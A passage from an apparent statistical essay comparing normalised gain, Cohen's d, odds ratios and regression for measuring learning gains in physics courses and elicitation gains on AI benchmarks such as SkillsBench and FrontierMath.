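Nissen and colleagues had tested their own conclusion in the same way. Male students usually start physics courses with higher scores, so a measure that favours high starters should make men appear to learn more. In 43 courses, the researchers calculated g and d separately for men and women. Men had the higher pretest average in 41 of them. Measured by g, men gained more in 33 of the 43 courses; measured by d, they gained more in 22. A chi-squared test put the probability of so large a difference arising by chance at 0.013. (The paper's discussion gives 23 courses for d, but only 22 fits the chi-squared value of 6.10 that it reports.)

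Nissen and colleagues called a course equitable if it didn't widen the gap between the groups' average scores. This invented course, with a standard deviation of 20 points throughout, meets that definition.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 40% | 30% |
| After the course | 64% | 55% |
| Percentage-point gain | 24 | 25 |
| Cohen's d | 1.20 | 1.25 |
| Normalised gain, g | 0.40 | 0.36 |

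The gap narrows from 10 points to 9. Women have the higher d, which agrees with the definition, but men have the higher g. The men learned 24 of the 60 points they were missing and the women 25 of 70, so g accurately describes the share that each group learned. It is a stricter standard of equity, because women would have to finish at 58% to match the men's g of 0.40, which would cut the gap to 6 points.

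People will regard g as biased against women if they think a fair course gives both groups the same gain in points, but not if they think it teaches both groups the same share of what they don't know. The data from the 43 courses show how often the choice of measure changes the verdict, but we can't use them to choose between these standards.

Nissen and colleagues describe two earlier disputes that can serve as outside evidence. In astronomy and biology courses, Willoughby and Metz found a learning gap in favour of men only when they calculated normalised gain. Other calculations of gain showed no difference, and neither did course grades or individual exams. That supports the case against g, since grades and exams are separate measures of what students know. In the second dispute, physicists had used g and average scores to conclude that the gender gap disappeared in their most interactive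 courses. Rodriguez and colleagues reanalysed the results using effect sizes and found that the gap never completely closed, so replacing g with d won't always make courses look fairer to women.

### Reasoning ability as a missing variable

Coletta and Steinert replied that g does correlate with pretest scores, but that Nissen and colleagues had misread the correlation. They blamed omitted variable bias, which arises when an analysis leaves out a factor, here reasoning ability, that affects both of the things it compares. Students who reason well tend to start with higher scores and also learn more from the course, so pretest scores and g rise together even if a high pretest score does nothing by itself to raise g. Coletta and Steinert argued that careful analysis of five examples, including one that Nissen and colleagues had cited against g, showed no bias towards high pretest scores.

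According to Christman and colleagues, Coletta and Phillips had found a correlation of 0.33 between normalised gain and scores on the Force Concept Inventory. In *Interpreting force concept inventory scores*, Coletta, Phillips and Steinert (2007) then looked for an explanation in students' scores on the SAT, a test of mathematical and verbal reasoning used in American university admissions. SAT scores correlated with individual students' normalised gains at 0.46 among 292 university students and at 0.57 among 335 students at a high school. One teacher had taught all the high-school students by the same general method, so differences in teaching are unlikely to explain the high-school correlation.

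Coletta and colleagues had found a similar pattern with Lawson's Classroom Test of Scientific Reasoning. The top quarter of students on this test averaged a normalised gain of over 0.6, and the bottom quarter averaged less than 0.3. Coletta and colleagues also cite a study of 12,000 high-school students that found no correlation between pretest scores and normalised gains. They suggest that the two are correlated among university students because the stronger reasoners have already learned more physics at school.

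To illustrate the effect, suppose that strong reasoners rise from 50% to 80%, a normalised gain (g) of 0.6, and weaker ones from 20% to 44%, a g of 0.3. The standard deviation within each group is 15 points. Two classes receive the same teaching, but strong reasoners make up three-quarters of one and a quarter of the other.

| | Three-quarters strong reasoners | One-quarter strong reasoners |
|---|---|---|
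| Pretest average | 42.5% | 27.5% |
| Final average | 71% | 53% |
| Normalised gain, g | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Cohen's d | 1.37 | 1.23 |

The class that started higher has a much higher g, although starting level made no difference within either group. Its Cohen's d is also higher, but by much less. A head of department could not tell from either measure that the teaching was the same.

This weakens the claim that the formula for g is at fault, but anyone who compares two classes by g alone will still tend to credit the teacher of the better-prepared class. Coletta and colleagues had already cautioned in 2007 that a class with a normalised gain of 0.6 hasn't necessarily had better teaching than one with 0.3. The remaining disagreement is over the remedy. Nissen and colleagues would replace g with d, while Coletta and Steinert would keep g and report a measure of reasoning ability beside it.

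Coletta and Steinert also argued that d is the less informative measure of teaching. One reason to agree is that d divides the gain by the standard deviation, which depends on who enrols. Suppose that two classes both rise from 30% to 45%. One admits anybody and has a standard deviation of 20 points, while the other selects students of similar ability and has a standard deviation of 10 points. Their values of d are 0.75 and 1.5, so the selective class appears to have done twice as well, although both classes have a g of 0.21.

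Nissen and colleagues see it as an advantage that a small spread in scores makes Cohen's d larger. Near the top or bottom of a test, scores bunch together and further change becomes less likely, so a gain of a given size deserves more credit, and dividing by the smaller standard deviation gives it more. This is reasonable when the limits of the test cause the bunching, but d increases in the same way when selective admission causes it.

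### Two meanings of bias

The two sides define "bias" differently. Nissen and colleagues call a measure biased if it tends to be higher for groups that start higher, while Coletta and Steinert call it biased only if a higher starting score raises it among students who are otherwise alike. The same data can show bias under the first definition but not the second.

In statistics, an estimate is usually called biased if it differs on average from the true value of what it estimates, and neither definition matches this. To apply the statistical definition, researchers would have to agree on what they are estimating. The natural estimate is g if they want the share of missing knowledge that a class acquired, and d if they want the change relative to the differences between students.

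The lack of correlation between d and pretest scores doesn't prove that d is fair. Nissen and colleagues object to g partly because prior achievement is one of the best-established predictors of future achievement. But if well-prepared students learn more, an accurate measure of learning should rise with the pretest score, and a measure that doesn't may miss a real difference.

Choosing the measure with the lower pretest correlation has also led to opposite choices in different data. Hake chose g because its correlation with the pretest was +0.02 in 62 courses, while Nissen and colleagues chose d because d's correlation was −0.11 in 89. In the course that Christman and colleagues followed, both measures were higher in semesters when better-prepared students enrolled. Random error in the scores probably doesn't explain a positive correlation with g, since it lowers the correlation. Whether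 the correlation is low seems to depend as much on which classes are sampled as on the formula.

Even Nissen and colleagues didn't think d was sufficient by itself. They asked researchers to also publish the averages, standard deviations, sample sizes, and the correlation between students' first and final scores. For studies of equity, they preferred to analyse each student's final score while controlling for the first.

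### What d needs in order to mean anything

The simplest way to interpret d is to compare a typical score after the course with all the scores before it. If both sets of scores are normally distributed with the same spread, a d of 0.5 means that the average student at the end would have scored higher than 69% of the class at the start. The figure is 58% for a d of 0.2 and 79% for a d of 0.8.

Nissen and colleagues acknowledge that scores on physics tests often break both conditions, because the scores cluster near the floor or ceiling. Christman and colleagues' traditional class had a pretest average of 23.6% and a standard deviation of 19 points. A normal distribution with those values would put about one student in nine below zero. By the end of the course, the standard deviation had grown to 27 points. Dividing the gain of 17.5 points by the pretest standard deviation gives 0.92, and dividing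 it by the later one gives 0.65. The d of 0.75 uses the pooled standard deviation, so it falls between these two rather different values. The calculation is correct, but d no longer converts reliably into the percentage of the class that an average student would overtake.

Pass/fail scores can't follow a normal distribution, because each is 0 or 1. For comparing two proportions, Cohen used a separate index, h. Each pass rate p is transformed into 2 arcsin √p, an angle in radians, and h is the difference between the two angles. The transformation stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 5% to 10% and one from 40% to 50% both give an h of about 0.2. Benchmark A has an h of 0.60 and benchmark B one of 0.25, almost the same as their values of d. Evaluators can therefore use h as a measure that behaves like d on pass rates without assuming that the scores are normal, although it still gives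 extra weight to gains near zero.

The standard deviation must also describe a population that somebody cares about. In a class, it describes how much students differ, and a teacher can judge whether an improvement of three-quarters of a standard deviation is worthwhile. When an evaluator calculates d from a single language model's results on 40 tasks, the standard deviation describes differences between the tasks, which depend largely on which tasks the benchmark's designers chose to include.

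## The case for modelling both scores

Normalised gain (g) and Cohen's d each reduce two scores to one ratio. Researchers can instead publish both scores and use regression to fit an equation that predicts the later score from the earlier one. The equation can include other influences, such as students' mathematics results or the kind of teaching they had.

Burkholder and colleagues compared g and d with two forms of regression and preferred regression, partly because of a statistical objection to g. According to Coletta's 2023 reply, they argued that the g values of all courses together roughly follow a Cauchy distribution, which has no mean or standard deviation. If so, an average g for a group of courses would be meaningless, and researchers couldn't use it to compare ways of teaching.

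### When a ratio has no average

A Cauchy distribution looks like a bell curve but has far more extreme values. It is the distribution of the ratio of two independent, normally distributed quantities that both have a mean of zero. The extreme values come from denominators close to zero. Denominators between 0.001 and 0.01 are about a tenth as common as those between 0.01 and 0.1, but the ratios they produce are about ten times as large. Each range therefore adds about the same amount to the average size of the ratio, and because there is always another range closer to zero, the total grows without limit. The average of a thousand such ratios varies as much as a single ratio.

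The denominator of g is the headroom, which is seldom close to zero. Hanč, Hančová and Borovský (2024), in *Novel computational approaches for ratio distributions with an application to Hake's ratio*, treated g as a ratio of two normal quantities and derived its exact distribution. That distribution depends mainly on b, the average headroom divided by its standard error. In their examples, a normal curve was a bad approximation when b was 1, a reasonable one when b was 7 and a good one when b was 25. University physics courses that they had followed for years typically had a b of 20 to 25.

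The exact distribution is a mixture of a Cauchy part and a better-behaved part. The Cauchy part has a weight of

exp(−(a² + b²)/2)

where a is a figure like b for the gain, adjusted for the gain's correlation with the headroom. In the same physics courses a was between 4 and 5, so the weight was below 10⁻⁹⁰. In theory g still has no mean, because a normal curve never quite reaches zero, but nobody would ever see the effect in data.

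In the data Coletta gave in reply, the g values of 114 classes taught by six instructors followed a normal distribution. Two larger samples were roughly normal and looked nothing like a Cauchy distribution. Hanč and colleagues found that their theory predicts the normal curve that fits such data.

Coletta is right about ordinary physics classes, since even the best-prepared class in Hake's survey had 29 points left to gain. Burkholder and colleagues' objection applies to groups that start close to full marks. For example, a model with a true pass rate of 95% on 40 tasks has a 13% chance of passing all 40 at baseline, which would leave g undefined.

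On very hard benchmarks, the objection applies to fold change instead, because its denominator is the baseline. A model with a true pass rate of 5% has the same 13% chance of solving none of the 40 tasks, which leaves the fold change undefined. The headroom is about 95 points, so g does not have this problem.

A normal distribution of g values justifies averaging them, but it doesn't make g fair for comparing classes that start at different levels. The best evidence for regression concerns these comparisons.

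### Spring classes and autumn classes

Christman and colleagues analysed the scores of 4,409 students who took the same mechanics course at an American university over nine years. Students who were ready for calculus on arrival usually took the course in the spring of their first year. Many of the autumn students had needed more preparation in mathematics first, and autumn classes had lower pretest scores. The teaching format was the same in both seasons, and the department assigned instructors more or less at random, so a measure of teaching quality shouldn't have differed between spring and autumn. But both g and d were higher in spring.

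To see why, Christman and colleagues plotted the average final score of students at each pretest score, which they call a conceptual growth curve. If g were the same for students at every starting level, the points would lie on the line

final score = g + (1 − g) × pretest score

with scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The real curve was steeper than this at low pretest scores and flattened out at high ones. A quadratic equation, with scores in percent, came closer:

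final score = 14.4 + 1.86 × pretest − 0.0104 × pretest²

The table shows what this equation implies for students at four starting levels in the same course.

| Pretest score | Predicted final score | Percentage-point gain | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | 22 | 0.24 |
| 20% | 47% | 27 | 0.34 |
| 35% | 67% | 32 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 81% | 31 | 0.63 |

The percentage-point gain varies by less than half, while g more than doubles. A class with more well-prepared students will therefore have a higher g even if the teaching is identical. Pawl, in *What can normalized gain reveal about individual learning on the FCI?*, also found that a class's average g was reasonably accurate for most students but not for those with the lowest starting scores.

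Comparing two classes against the curve can reverse their ranking by normalised gain. In Christman and colleagues' data, the section with the lowest pretest average rose from 15% to 25%, and the section with the highest rose from 32% to 48%. Their g values are 0.12 and 0.24, which suggests that the better-prepared section learned twice as much. But the curve predicts post-test scores of 37% for students who start at 15% and 67% for those who start at 32%, so the weaker section finished 12 points below its prediction and the stronger one 19 points below.

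Christman and colleagues also used their equations to compare their course with one at another institution. Their course had a reported g of 0.36, which had disappointed its staff, while the other had a g of about 0.52 and an average pretest score of 43.5%. They calculated that their course would have had a g of 0.57 with students like those at the other institution, or 0.62 after also allowing for mathematics scores.

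Those two figures are probably too high, because Christman and colleagues put the class average into an equation for individual students. When a curve flattens out, the average of the students' predicted scores is lower than the prediction for the average student. In their own data, the equation predicts 52% for a student at the overall pretest average of 23%, but the average final score was 48%. If the other institution's pretest scores were as spread out as theirs, correcting for this would reduce 0.57 to about 0.51, which is level with the other course, and 0.62 to about 0.57. Predicting each student's score before averaging would avoid the error.

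The growth curve can also show who benefits from a change in teaching. The university at first paid undergraduate assistants to help students through tutorials, then switched to a cheaper arrangement. Final scores were about 5 points higher under the first system, after allowing for pretest and mathematics scores. Separate curves for each system show that the best-prepared students did about equally well under both, and that those with extremely low pretest scores didn't benefit from the assistants either.

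### Different classes with the same averages

A class average can't show which students gained. Zu (2026), in *A Framework for Characterizing Learning Contributions Across the Initial-Achievement Spectrum*, simulated five classes of 10,000 students. In every class, the average score on a 30-question test rose from 10 to 17.5 and the standard deviations were the same, so all five had practically the same g, 0.375, and the same d. They differed only in the slope of the regression line, which is how many extra points on the final test went with each extra point on the pretest.

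In the class with a slope of 0.2, a student who started with 8 correct answers had an expected g of 0.41, and one who started with 12 had an expected g of 0.33. In the class with a slope of 1.2, the figures were 0.32 and 0.44. The first class helped its weaker students more and the second helped its stronger students more, but the class-level values of g and d did not differ enough to distinguish the classes.

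Zu proves that, if the regression line is straight, expected g is the same at every starting score only when the slope equals

(maximum score − final average) / (maximum score − pretest average)

which is 1 minus the class's g. Below this value, g falls as the starting score rises, and above it, g rises. In Christman and colleagues' course, the best straight line had a slope of 1.02 and the critical value was about 0.68, so students who started higher had a higher g. The opposite happened among the 135 trainee teachers whom Zu followed through seven weeks of lessons on electric circuits. The slope was 0.29 and the critical value was 0.88.

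Luck probably explains some of Zu's result. The trainees averaged only 7 out of 29 on the pretest, so many of the higher scores must have included lucky guesses that the trainees couldn't repeat. Such errors flatten the regression line, so they can distort regression in the same way as individual gains.

### A weighted gain that fails at zero

A group of medical educators has tried to correct for the starting level without fitting a model. Their weighted gain score is

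(post − pre) × pre / µ

with scores in percent. The constant µ was originally the class's average pretest score, with 50 as the default. A student who rises from 40% to 70% has a weighted gain of 30 × 40/50, or 24. Multiplying by the pretest score reduces the credit for gains that start low, because low starters have more room to improve.

Aliyev, Backhaus and colleagues, in *Comparing the Weighted Gain Score and a Rasch-Based Approach* (2026), checked the weighted gain against a statistical model of students' ability. The two measures correlated at 0.93 among 170 medical students who answered nine multiple-choice questions. The correlation was almost as high, 0.92, among 1,000 simulated students whose scores on both tests were pure chance. The measures may therefore agree this closely only because both depend on the difference between the same two scores.

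The weighted gain is unsuitable for hard benchmarks. It is only 2 for benchmark A, where the model went from 2 to 10 of 40 tasks, but 12.5 for benchmark B, where it went from 20 to 25. If the baseline is zero, the weighted gain is zero even if the model later solves every task. Aliyev and colleagues acknowledge this but consider a zero unlikely on multiple-choice tests, where students can guess. They suggest leaving out such cases or adding a small amount to the score. With half a success and half a failure added to both results, a rise from 0 to 10 of 40 tasks would still have a weighted gain of only 0.6.

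### Logistic regression for pass/fail tasks

The Rasch model, which Aliyev and colleagues used as their standard, is better suited to benchmarks. It assumes that a student's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the difference between the student's ability and the question's difficulty. It measures both in log odds, the logarithm of the odds of success, which has no upper or lower limit. Predicted pass rates can therefore approach 0% or 100% but never go past them.

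For elicitation, an evaluator can replace the student's ability with a term for the method:

log odds of success = effect of elicitation − difficulty of the task

The effect is zero for baseline attempts. Exponentiating the effect gives an odds ratio, the factor by which elicitation multiplies the odds of success on each task. The model is a logistic regression with task effects. *Scoring and then analyzing or analyzing while scoring* (Greenwood and Jesse, 2014) uses a similar model to estimate students' scores, the difficulty of each question and changes over time together, for researchers who lack the large samples that test designers normally need.

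On benchmark A, the odds ratio calculated from the totals is 6.3, but adjusting for task difficulty raises it to 9. The model attempted each task once before elicitation and once after, and a task with the same result both times gives no information about the effect. The adjusted odds ratio is therefore the number of tasks solved only after elicitation divided by the number solved only before, which is 9 divided by 1. On benchmark B, these numbers are eight and three, so the adjusted odds ratio is 2.7, compared with 1.7 from the totals.

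The odds ratio for a single task can differ from the odds ratio for the whole benchmark, and both are correct. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks are easy, with a pass rate that rises from 50% to 90%, and half are hard, with a pass rate that rises from 1% to 8.3%. The odds of passing have risen ninefold on every task, but the overall pass rate has risen from 25.5% to 49.2%, an odds ratio of only 2.8. Evaluators should specify which of the two ratios they are reporting.

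Software can also give the wrong odds ratio. Standard logistic regression with a separate difficulty for each task would give benchmark A an odds ratio of 81, the square of the correct value, because two attempts are too few to estimate a task's difficulty. Conditional logistic regression avoids this error by using only the tasks whose results changed. Mixed models, such as Greenwood and Jesse's, avoid it by assuming that task difficulties follow a common distribution.

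The version with task effects has the advantage that its odds ratio isn't changed by tasks no model can solve. If benchmark A had another 100 such tasks, g would fall from 0.21 to 0.06 and the odds ratio from the totals would fall from 6.3 to 5.3, but the odds ratio with task effects would still be 9. However, that 9 depends on only ten of the original 40 tasks. If two of those ten had been lost and eight newly solved, it would have been 4.

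The model also assumes that elicitation multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. This is no more certain than the assumption behind g, that a method repairs the same share of failures at every baseline. Evaluators who run each task many times can check the model's assumption by comparing the odds ratios of easy and hard tasks. With one attempt per task, the earlier score is either a pass or a fail, so a model of the later score needs only two numbers, the later pass rate on tasks that failed at baseline and the later pass rate on tasks that passed. These rates were 24% and 50% on benchmark A, and 40% and 85% on benchmark B.

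### When the baseline is zero

Suppose a model solves none of 40 tasks at baseline and 10 after elicitation. The baseline odds are zero, so the odds ratio is infinite, with or without task effects. Regression on the baseline scores is also impossible, because every task has a baseline score of zero.

A common remedy is to add a small count, often 0.5, to the successes and failures of both results before calculating the odds.

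| Count added | Odds ratio, 0 to 10 of 40 | Odds ratio, 2 to 10 of 40 | g, 0 to 10 of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | infinite | 6.3 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 135 | 6.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 28 | 5.3 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 15 | 4.6 | 0.24 |

The added count makes the odds ratio finite but also largely determines it. There is no strong reason to prefer 0.5 to 0.1, yet the choice changes the ratio almost fivefold. The choice matters much less if the baseline has as few as two successes.

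A Bayesian analysis makes a similar adjustment to adding a count, but states its assumptions openly. It combines the results with a prior, which describes the odds ratios the evaluator considers plausible before seeing the data. With ten newly solved tasks and none lost, an evaluator who expects most elicitation methods to have an odds ratio between 1/7 and 7 would get a best estimate of about 5. One who allows anything from 1/50 to 50 would get about 14. Results from earlier studies of similar methods can justify a prior, whereas an added count is usually just a convention. An evaluator without such results would do better to report the two counts, 0 of 40 and 10 of 40, and run the baseline more times to find out how far above zero its solve rate is.

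Cohen's h stays finite without adjustment. On benchmark A, the transformed pass rates are 0.45 at baseline and 1.05 afterwards, so h is 0.60. If the baseline were zero, which transforms to zero, the same later result would give an h of 1.05. But h gives a lot of weight to the first few successes. Solving one task of 40 after solving none gives an h of 0.32, more than the 0.25 for benchmark B, where the model solved five more tasks than at baseline.

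### The demand for a single number

The main practical objection to modelling both scores is that a curve or an equation is harder to use than a single number. A teacher may want to rank several courses, and a safety policy may need a figure to compare with a threshold. McKagan and colleagues see g as useful to physics teachers partly because it lets them compare courses using one number, with familiar ranges for low, medium and high.

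Christman and colleagues accept the need and propose a different number, the final score a course would produce if its students started at a standard level. They suggest a pretest average of 35%, which they consider typical of American universities other than the most selective. Their equation gives their own course a corrected score of 67%. They want researchers to publish this score alongside the curve and, above all, a table of the average final score at every pretest score, so that readers can correct to any other starting level.

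Evaluators could similarly report the pass rate that a method would reach from a standard baseline. Based on the odds ratios from the totals, a pass rate of 10% would rise to 41% with the method tested on benchmark A and to 16% with the one tested on benchmark B. The figure for B is much less reliable, because that method's effect was measured from a baseline of 50% rather than 10%. Christman and colleagues had some students at almost every starting level, but an evaluator with one model and one benchmark has only one baseline, so should choose a standard baseline close to it.

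## Why the two measures disagree on pass/fail tasks

When every score is a pass or a fail, normalised gain (g) and Cohen's d depend only on the baseline pass rate, p, and the later pass rate, q. Writing both formulas in terms of p and q shows why the two measures rank benchmarks A and B in opposite orders, and at which baselines they are likely to disagree on real results.

### Normalised gain as a cut in failures

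The gain, q − p, equals the baseline failure rate, 1 − p, minus the later failure rate, 1 − q. Dividing it by the headroom, which is also 1 − p, gives

g = 1 − (1 − q)/(1 − p)

Normalised gain (g) is the proportion by which elicitation cut the failure rate. For a fixed set of tasks, this equals the net number of newly solved tasks divided by the number that failed at baseline. On benchmark A, failures fell from 38 to 30, so g is 8/38, or 21%. On benchmark B, they fell from 20 to 15, so g is 5/20, or 25%. Medical researchers use the same formula for treatments that prevent deaths and call the result the relative risk reduction.

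Fold change compares success rates the way g compares failure rates, so both depend on which outcome the evaluator counts as a success. Suppose a benchmark has 40 harmful requests, and a new prompt raises the number the model complies with from 2 to 10. If compliance counts as success, g is 8/38, or 0.21. If refusal counts as success, the score falls from 38 to 30, and g is −8/2, or −4. Cohen's d changes only in sign, from 0.58 to −0.58.

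### Why A and B change places

For pass/fail scores, the squared standard deviation is p(1 − p) at baseline and q(1 − q) afterwards, so

d = (q − p) / √([p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)]/2)

If m is the midpoint between the two pass rates, the denominator equals √(m(1 − m) − (q − p)²/4). For a fixed q − p, it depends only on m. It is largest when m is 50% and shrinks as m approaches 0% or 100%.

The gain was 20 points on A and 12.5 on B, so A's was 1.6 times as large. Normalised gain (g) divides this by headroom, and A's headroom was 1.9 times B's, so A has the lower g. Cohen's d divides the gain by the standard deviation, and A's standard deviation was only 0.7 times B's, so A's d is 2.3 times B's.

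The reversal occurs over a range of scores. If B's results stay the same and A still starts with 2 tasks solved, the two measures disagree for any later score on A from 5 to 11 tasks. Both favour B if A's later score is 4 or lower, and both favour A if it is 12 or higher.

Below the middle of the scale, a higher baseline means less headroom but more spread, so the same gain produces a higher g and a lower d. Above the middle, headroom and spread both shrink as the baseline rises, so g and d both increase. The two measures are therefore most likely to conflict on hard benchmarks. The next table shows g and d for solving four more tasks out of 40, a gain of 10 percentage points, from seven baselines.

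| Tasks solved, of 40 | Fold change | Odds ratio | g | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | undefined | infinite | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| 2 to 6 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| 10 to 14 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| 18 to 22 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 26 to 30 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 34 to 38 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| 36 to 40 | 1.1 | infinite | 1.00 | 0.47 |

The odds ratio and d treat the two ends of the scale alike, so each has the same value in the first and last rows. Normalised gain is ten times as large in the last row as in the first.

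The practical difference can be large even in the middle of the scale. A model that starts at 60% would match benchmark A's g by reaching 68%, but would have to reach 85% to match A's d.

### When the baseline approaches zero

When the baseline is zero, the headroom is 1 and g equals q. Normalised gain then equals the percentage-point gain, so reporting both adds nothing. On benchmark A, they differ by less than what one task adds to the score. Comparing benchmarks with baselines of 1% and 4% by g is no better than comparing them by percentage points, because their headroom is nearly the same.

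Cohen's d behaves differently. With p at zero, the baseline scores have no spread, and the formula becomes

d = q / √(q(1 − q)/2) = √(2q/(1 − q))

When a model solves no tasks at first, d is the square root of twice the later odds of success. At low success rates, each additional solved task therefore raises d by less than the one before, as also happens with Cohen's h. A model that goes from 0 to 1 task out of 40 has a d of 0.23. A second task raises d by another 0.10 and a third by 0.08. Doubling a low d takes about four times as many solved tasks.

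When the baseline pass rate is zero, Cohen's d is finite only because the pooled standard deviation includes the later scores. Some researchers divide by the baseline standard deviation alone, which is zero in this case, so their version would be infinite.

Adding impossible questions to a test doesn't change a class's d, but adding impossible tasks to a benchmark lowers d when it is calculated across pass/fail tasks. Adding 100 impossible tasks to benchmark A would divide the gain by 3.5 but the pooled standard deviation by only 1.7, so d would fall from 0.58 to 0.28. The proportional drop in g would be larger, but an evaluator who suspects that some tasks are impossible can't avoid the problem by switching to d.

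Fold change grows without limit as the baseline pass rate approaches zero. If the later pass rate is 25%, the fold change is 5 from a baseline of 5%, 25 from a baseline of 1%, and 250 from a baseline of 0.1%. Forty tasks are far too few to tell the last two baselines apart.

### When the baseline approaches one

Near full marks, g is less stable than d. Its denominator is the number of tasks that failed at baseline, so each task gained or lost changes g by 1 divided by that number. One more solved task adds 0.03 to g if 38 tasks failed at baseline, but 0.5 if only two did. A model that goes from 38 to 39 tasks out of 40 has halved its failures, so its g is 0.5, while its d is only 0.13. If it had dropped from 38 to 37 instead, g would have been −0.5.

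Near the ceiling, a g of 0.5 does mean that failures have halved, which matters a great deal if each failure is a crashed server or a wrong diagnosis. But a model that goes from solving 2 tasks to solving 21 also has a g of 0.5, so a reader who sees only g can't distinguish the two cases.

### SkillsBench

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few language model benchmarks to report normalised gain, which it adopts directly from Hake. It measures how much "skills" help a model complete practical tasks, such as analysing financial filings or scheduling a factory. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts and templates, that the model can consult as it works. The model itself doesn't change, so using skills is a form of elicitation. A program marks each attempt as pass or fail.

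The first version of SkillsBench, from February 2026, had 84 tasks and seven configurations, each a model combined with the software that runs it. Each configuration attempted every task five times with skills and five times without. SkillsBench doesn't report d, so the d values below were calculated from its pass rates using the formula above. The calculation treats every attempt as a separate score, which is one possible choice when a model attempts each task several times.

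| Model | Without skills | With skills | Percentage-point gain | Fold change | g | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 27.7% | 16.7 | 2.5 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 27.6% | 41.2% | 13.6 | 1.5 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.3% | 48.7% | 17.4 | 1.6 | 0.25 | 0.36 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro tie on g at 18.8%, but Haiku's d is 1.5 times Pro's. About half of that difference comes from Haiku's larger gain in points, and the rest from its smaller spread. The two measures rank Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash in opposite orders, as they did with A and B. Flash gained slightly more points and cut its failures by a larger share, but Haiku has the higher d.

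Li and colleagues warned in the first version of their paper that a rise from 90% to 95% and a rise from 10% to 55% both give a g of 0.5. Cohen's d is 0.19 for the first rise and 1.10 for the second. In the current version, they interpret g alongside the percentage-point gain to avoid being misled when scores are close to 100%.

The first version also had a category with a baseline near zero, manufacturing, where the pass rate rose from 1.0% to 42.9%. That is a gain of 41.9 points, with a g of 0.42, a d of 1.17 and a fold change of 43. If the baseline had been 2%, the fold change would have been 21 and the other measures would hardly have changed. The current version places its manufacturing tasks in a broader category with energy and control problems, where the average pass rate rises from 23.9% to 39.6%, a fold change of 1.7.

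### The same pattern with newer models

The current version has 87 tasks and 18 configurations, with three attempts at each task in each condition. Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The 18 g values average 25.5%, and g calculated from the average pass rates is 25.1%. Skills would probably help less on unselected tasks, because Li and colleagues rejected proposed tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

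The new results include none of the three models in the table above, but two other models also tie on g. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 33.5% to 47.2% and MiniMax M2.7 from 18.1% to 34.9%, and both have a g of 20.5%. However, d is 0.28 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.39 for MiniMax M2.7.

The two measures rank the 18 configurations quite differently. GPT-5.5, running in the agent software OpenHands, had the highest pass rate with skills, 67.3%. It ranks fifth by g but twelfth by d, because its baseline was 51.5%, near the 50% at which the spread of pass/fail scores is greatest. The measures put 21 of the 153 possible pairs of configurations in opposite orders, and in all 21 the configuration with the higher g had the higher baseline.

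The two measures can also rank losses differently. Li and colleagues had three configurations write their own skills and attempt the tasks with only those, and all three did worse than with no skills. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex software fell from 46.8% to 35.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in Google's Gemini CLI fell from 36.0% to 24.5%. Gemini lost slightly more in percentage points (11.5 against 11.3) and by d (−0.25 against −0.23). GPT-5.5 lost more by g (−0.21 against −0.18) because it started with fewer failures, so a similar number of new ones was a larger proportional increase.

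Results for single tasks are a good test of how the two measures behave when the pass rate starts near zero. Each of 18 configurations attempted every task three times without skills and three times with them, giving 54 attempts per task in each condition. Three of the ten tasks that improved most each had 37 successes with skills, a pass rate of 68.5%. Without skills, they had zero, one and two successes.

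| Task | Successes without skills, of 54 | Percentage-point gain | Fold change | g | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing financial filings | 0 | 68.5 | undefined | 0.69 | 2.09 |
| Identifying flood risk | 1 | 66.7 | 37 | 0.68 | 1.95 |
| Measuring an earthquake's distance from a plate boundary | 2 | 64.8 | 18.5 | 0.67 | 1.83 |

One or two lucky attempts could explain the baseline differences between these tasks, so a useful measure should give them nearly equal values. The percentage-point gain and g are nearly equal across the tasks, and d varies only a little more. Fold change is undefined for the first task, and its value for the second is twice its value for the third.

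### From floor to ceiling

Scores on a benchmark may not stay near zero for long. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the best score was 2.0% before OpenAI's o3 model and 24% after it, and reached 40.7% by the end of 2025. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the score was 94% by September 2026.

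These scores come from successive models, so they reflect general progress rather than elicitation. But they show how each measure changes as a series of gains covers the whole scale.

| Change in best score | Percentage-point gain | Fold change | g | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 24% | 22 | 12 | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| 24% to 40.7% | 16.7 | 1.7 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| 40.7% to 94% | 53.3 | 2.3 | 0.90 | 1.38 |
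| Whole period, 2% to 94% | 92 | 47 | 0.94 | 4.72 |

The first two steps were equal by g, but the first was almost twice as large as the second by d. The first step was by far the largest of the three by fold change, and the last was the largest by every other measure.

The measures also differ in how the three steps combine into the total in the bottom row. Percentage-point gains add up to the total, and fold changes multiply to it. Normalised gains combine through the share of failures that remain. After the first step 78% of failures remained, after the second 78% of those, and after the third 10% of those, which leaves 6% and an overall g of 0.94. The three values of d have no such relationship to the total. They add up to 2.43, about half of the overall 4.72, because the intermediate scores were more spread out than the first and last scores. An evaluator who improves a prompt, then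 adds tools, then fine-tunes the model therefore can't add the three values of d to find the overall effect.

Todd argues that some forecasts were too low because forecasters didn't appreciate that, when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a jump from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%. Fold change is the same for both jumps, but g is 0.02 for the first and 0.11 for the second, and d is 0.12 and 0.28. Fold change may well be the best guide to how a low score will grow, but it has to fail at higher scores, since a score of 60% can't double.

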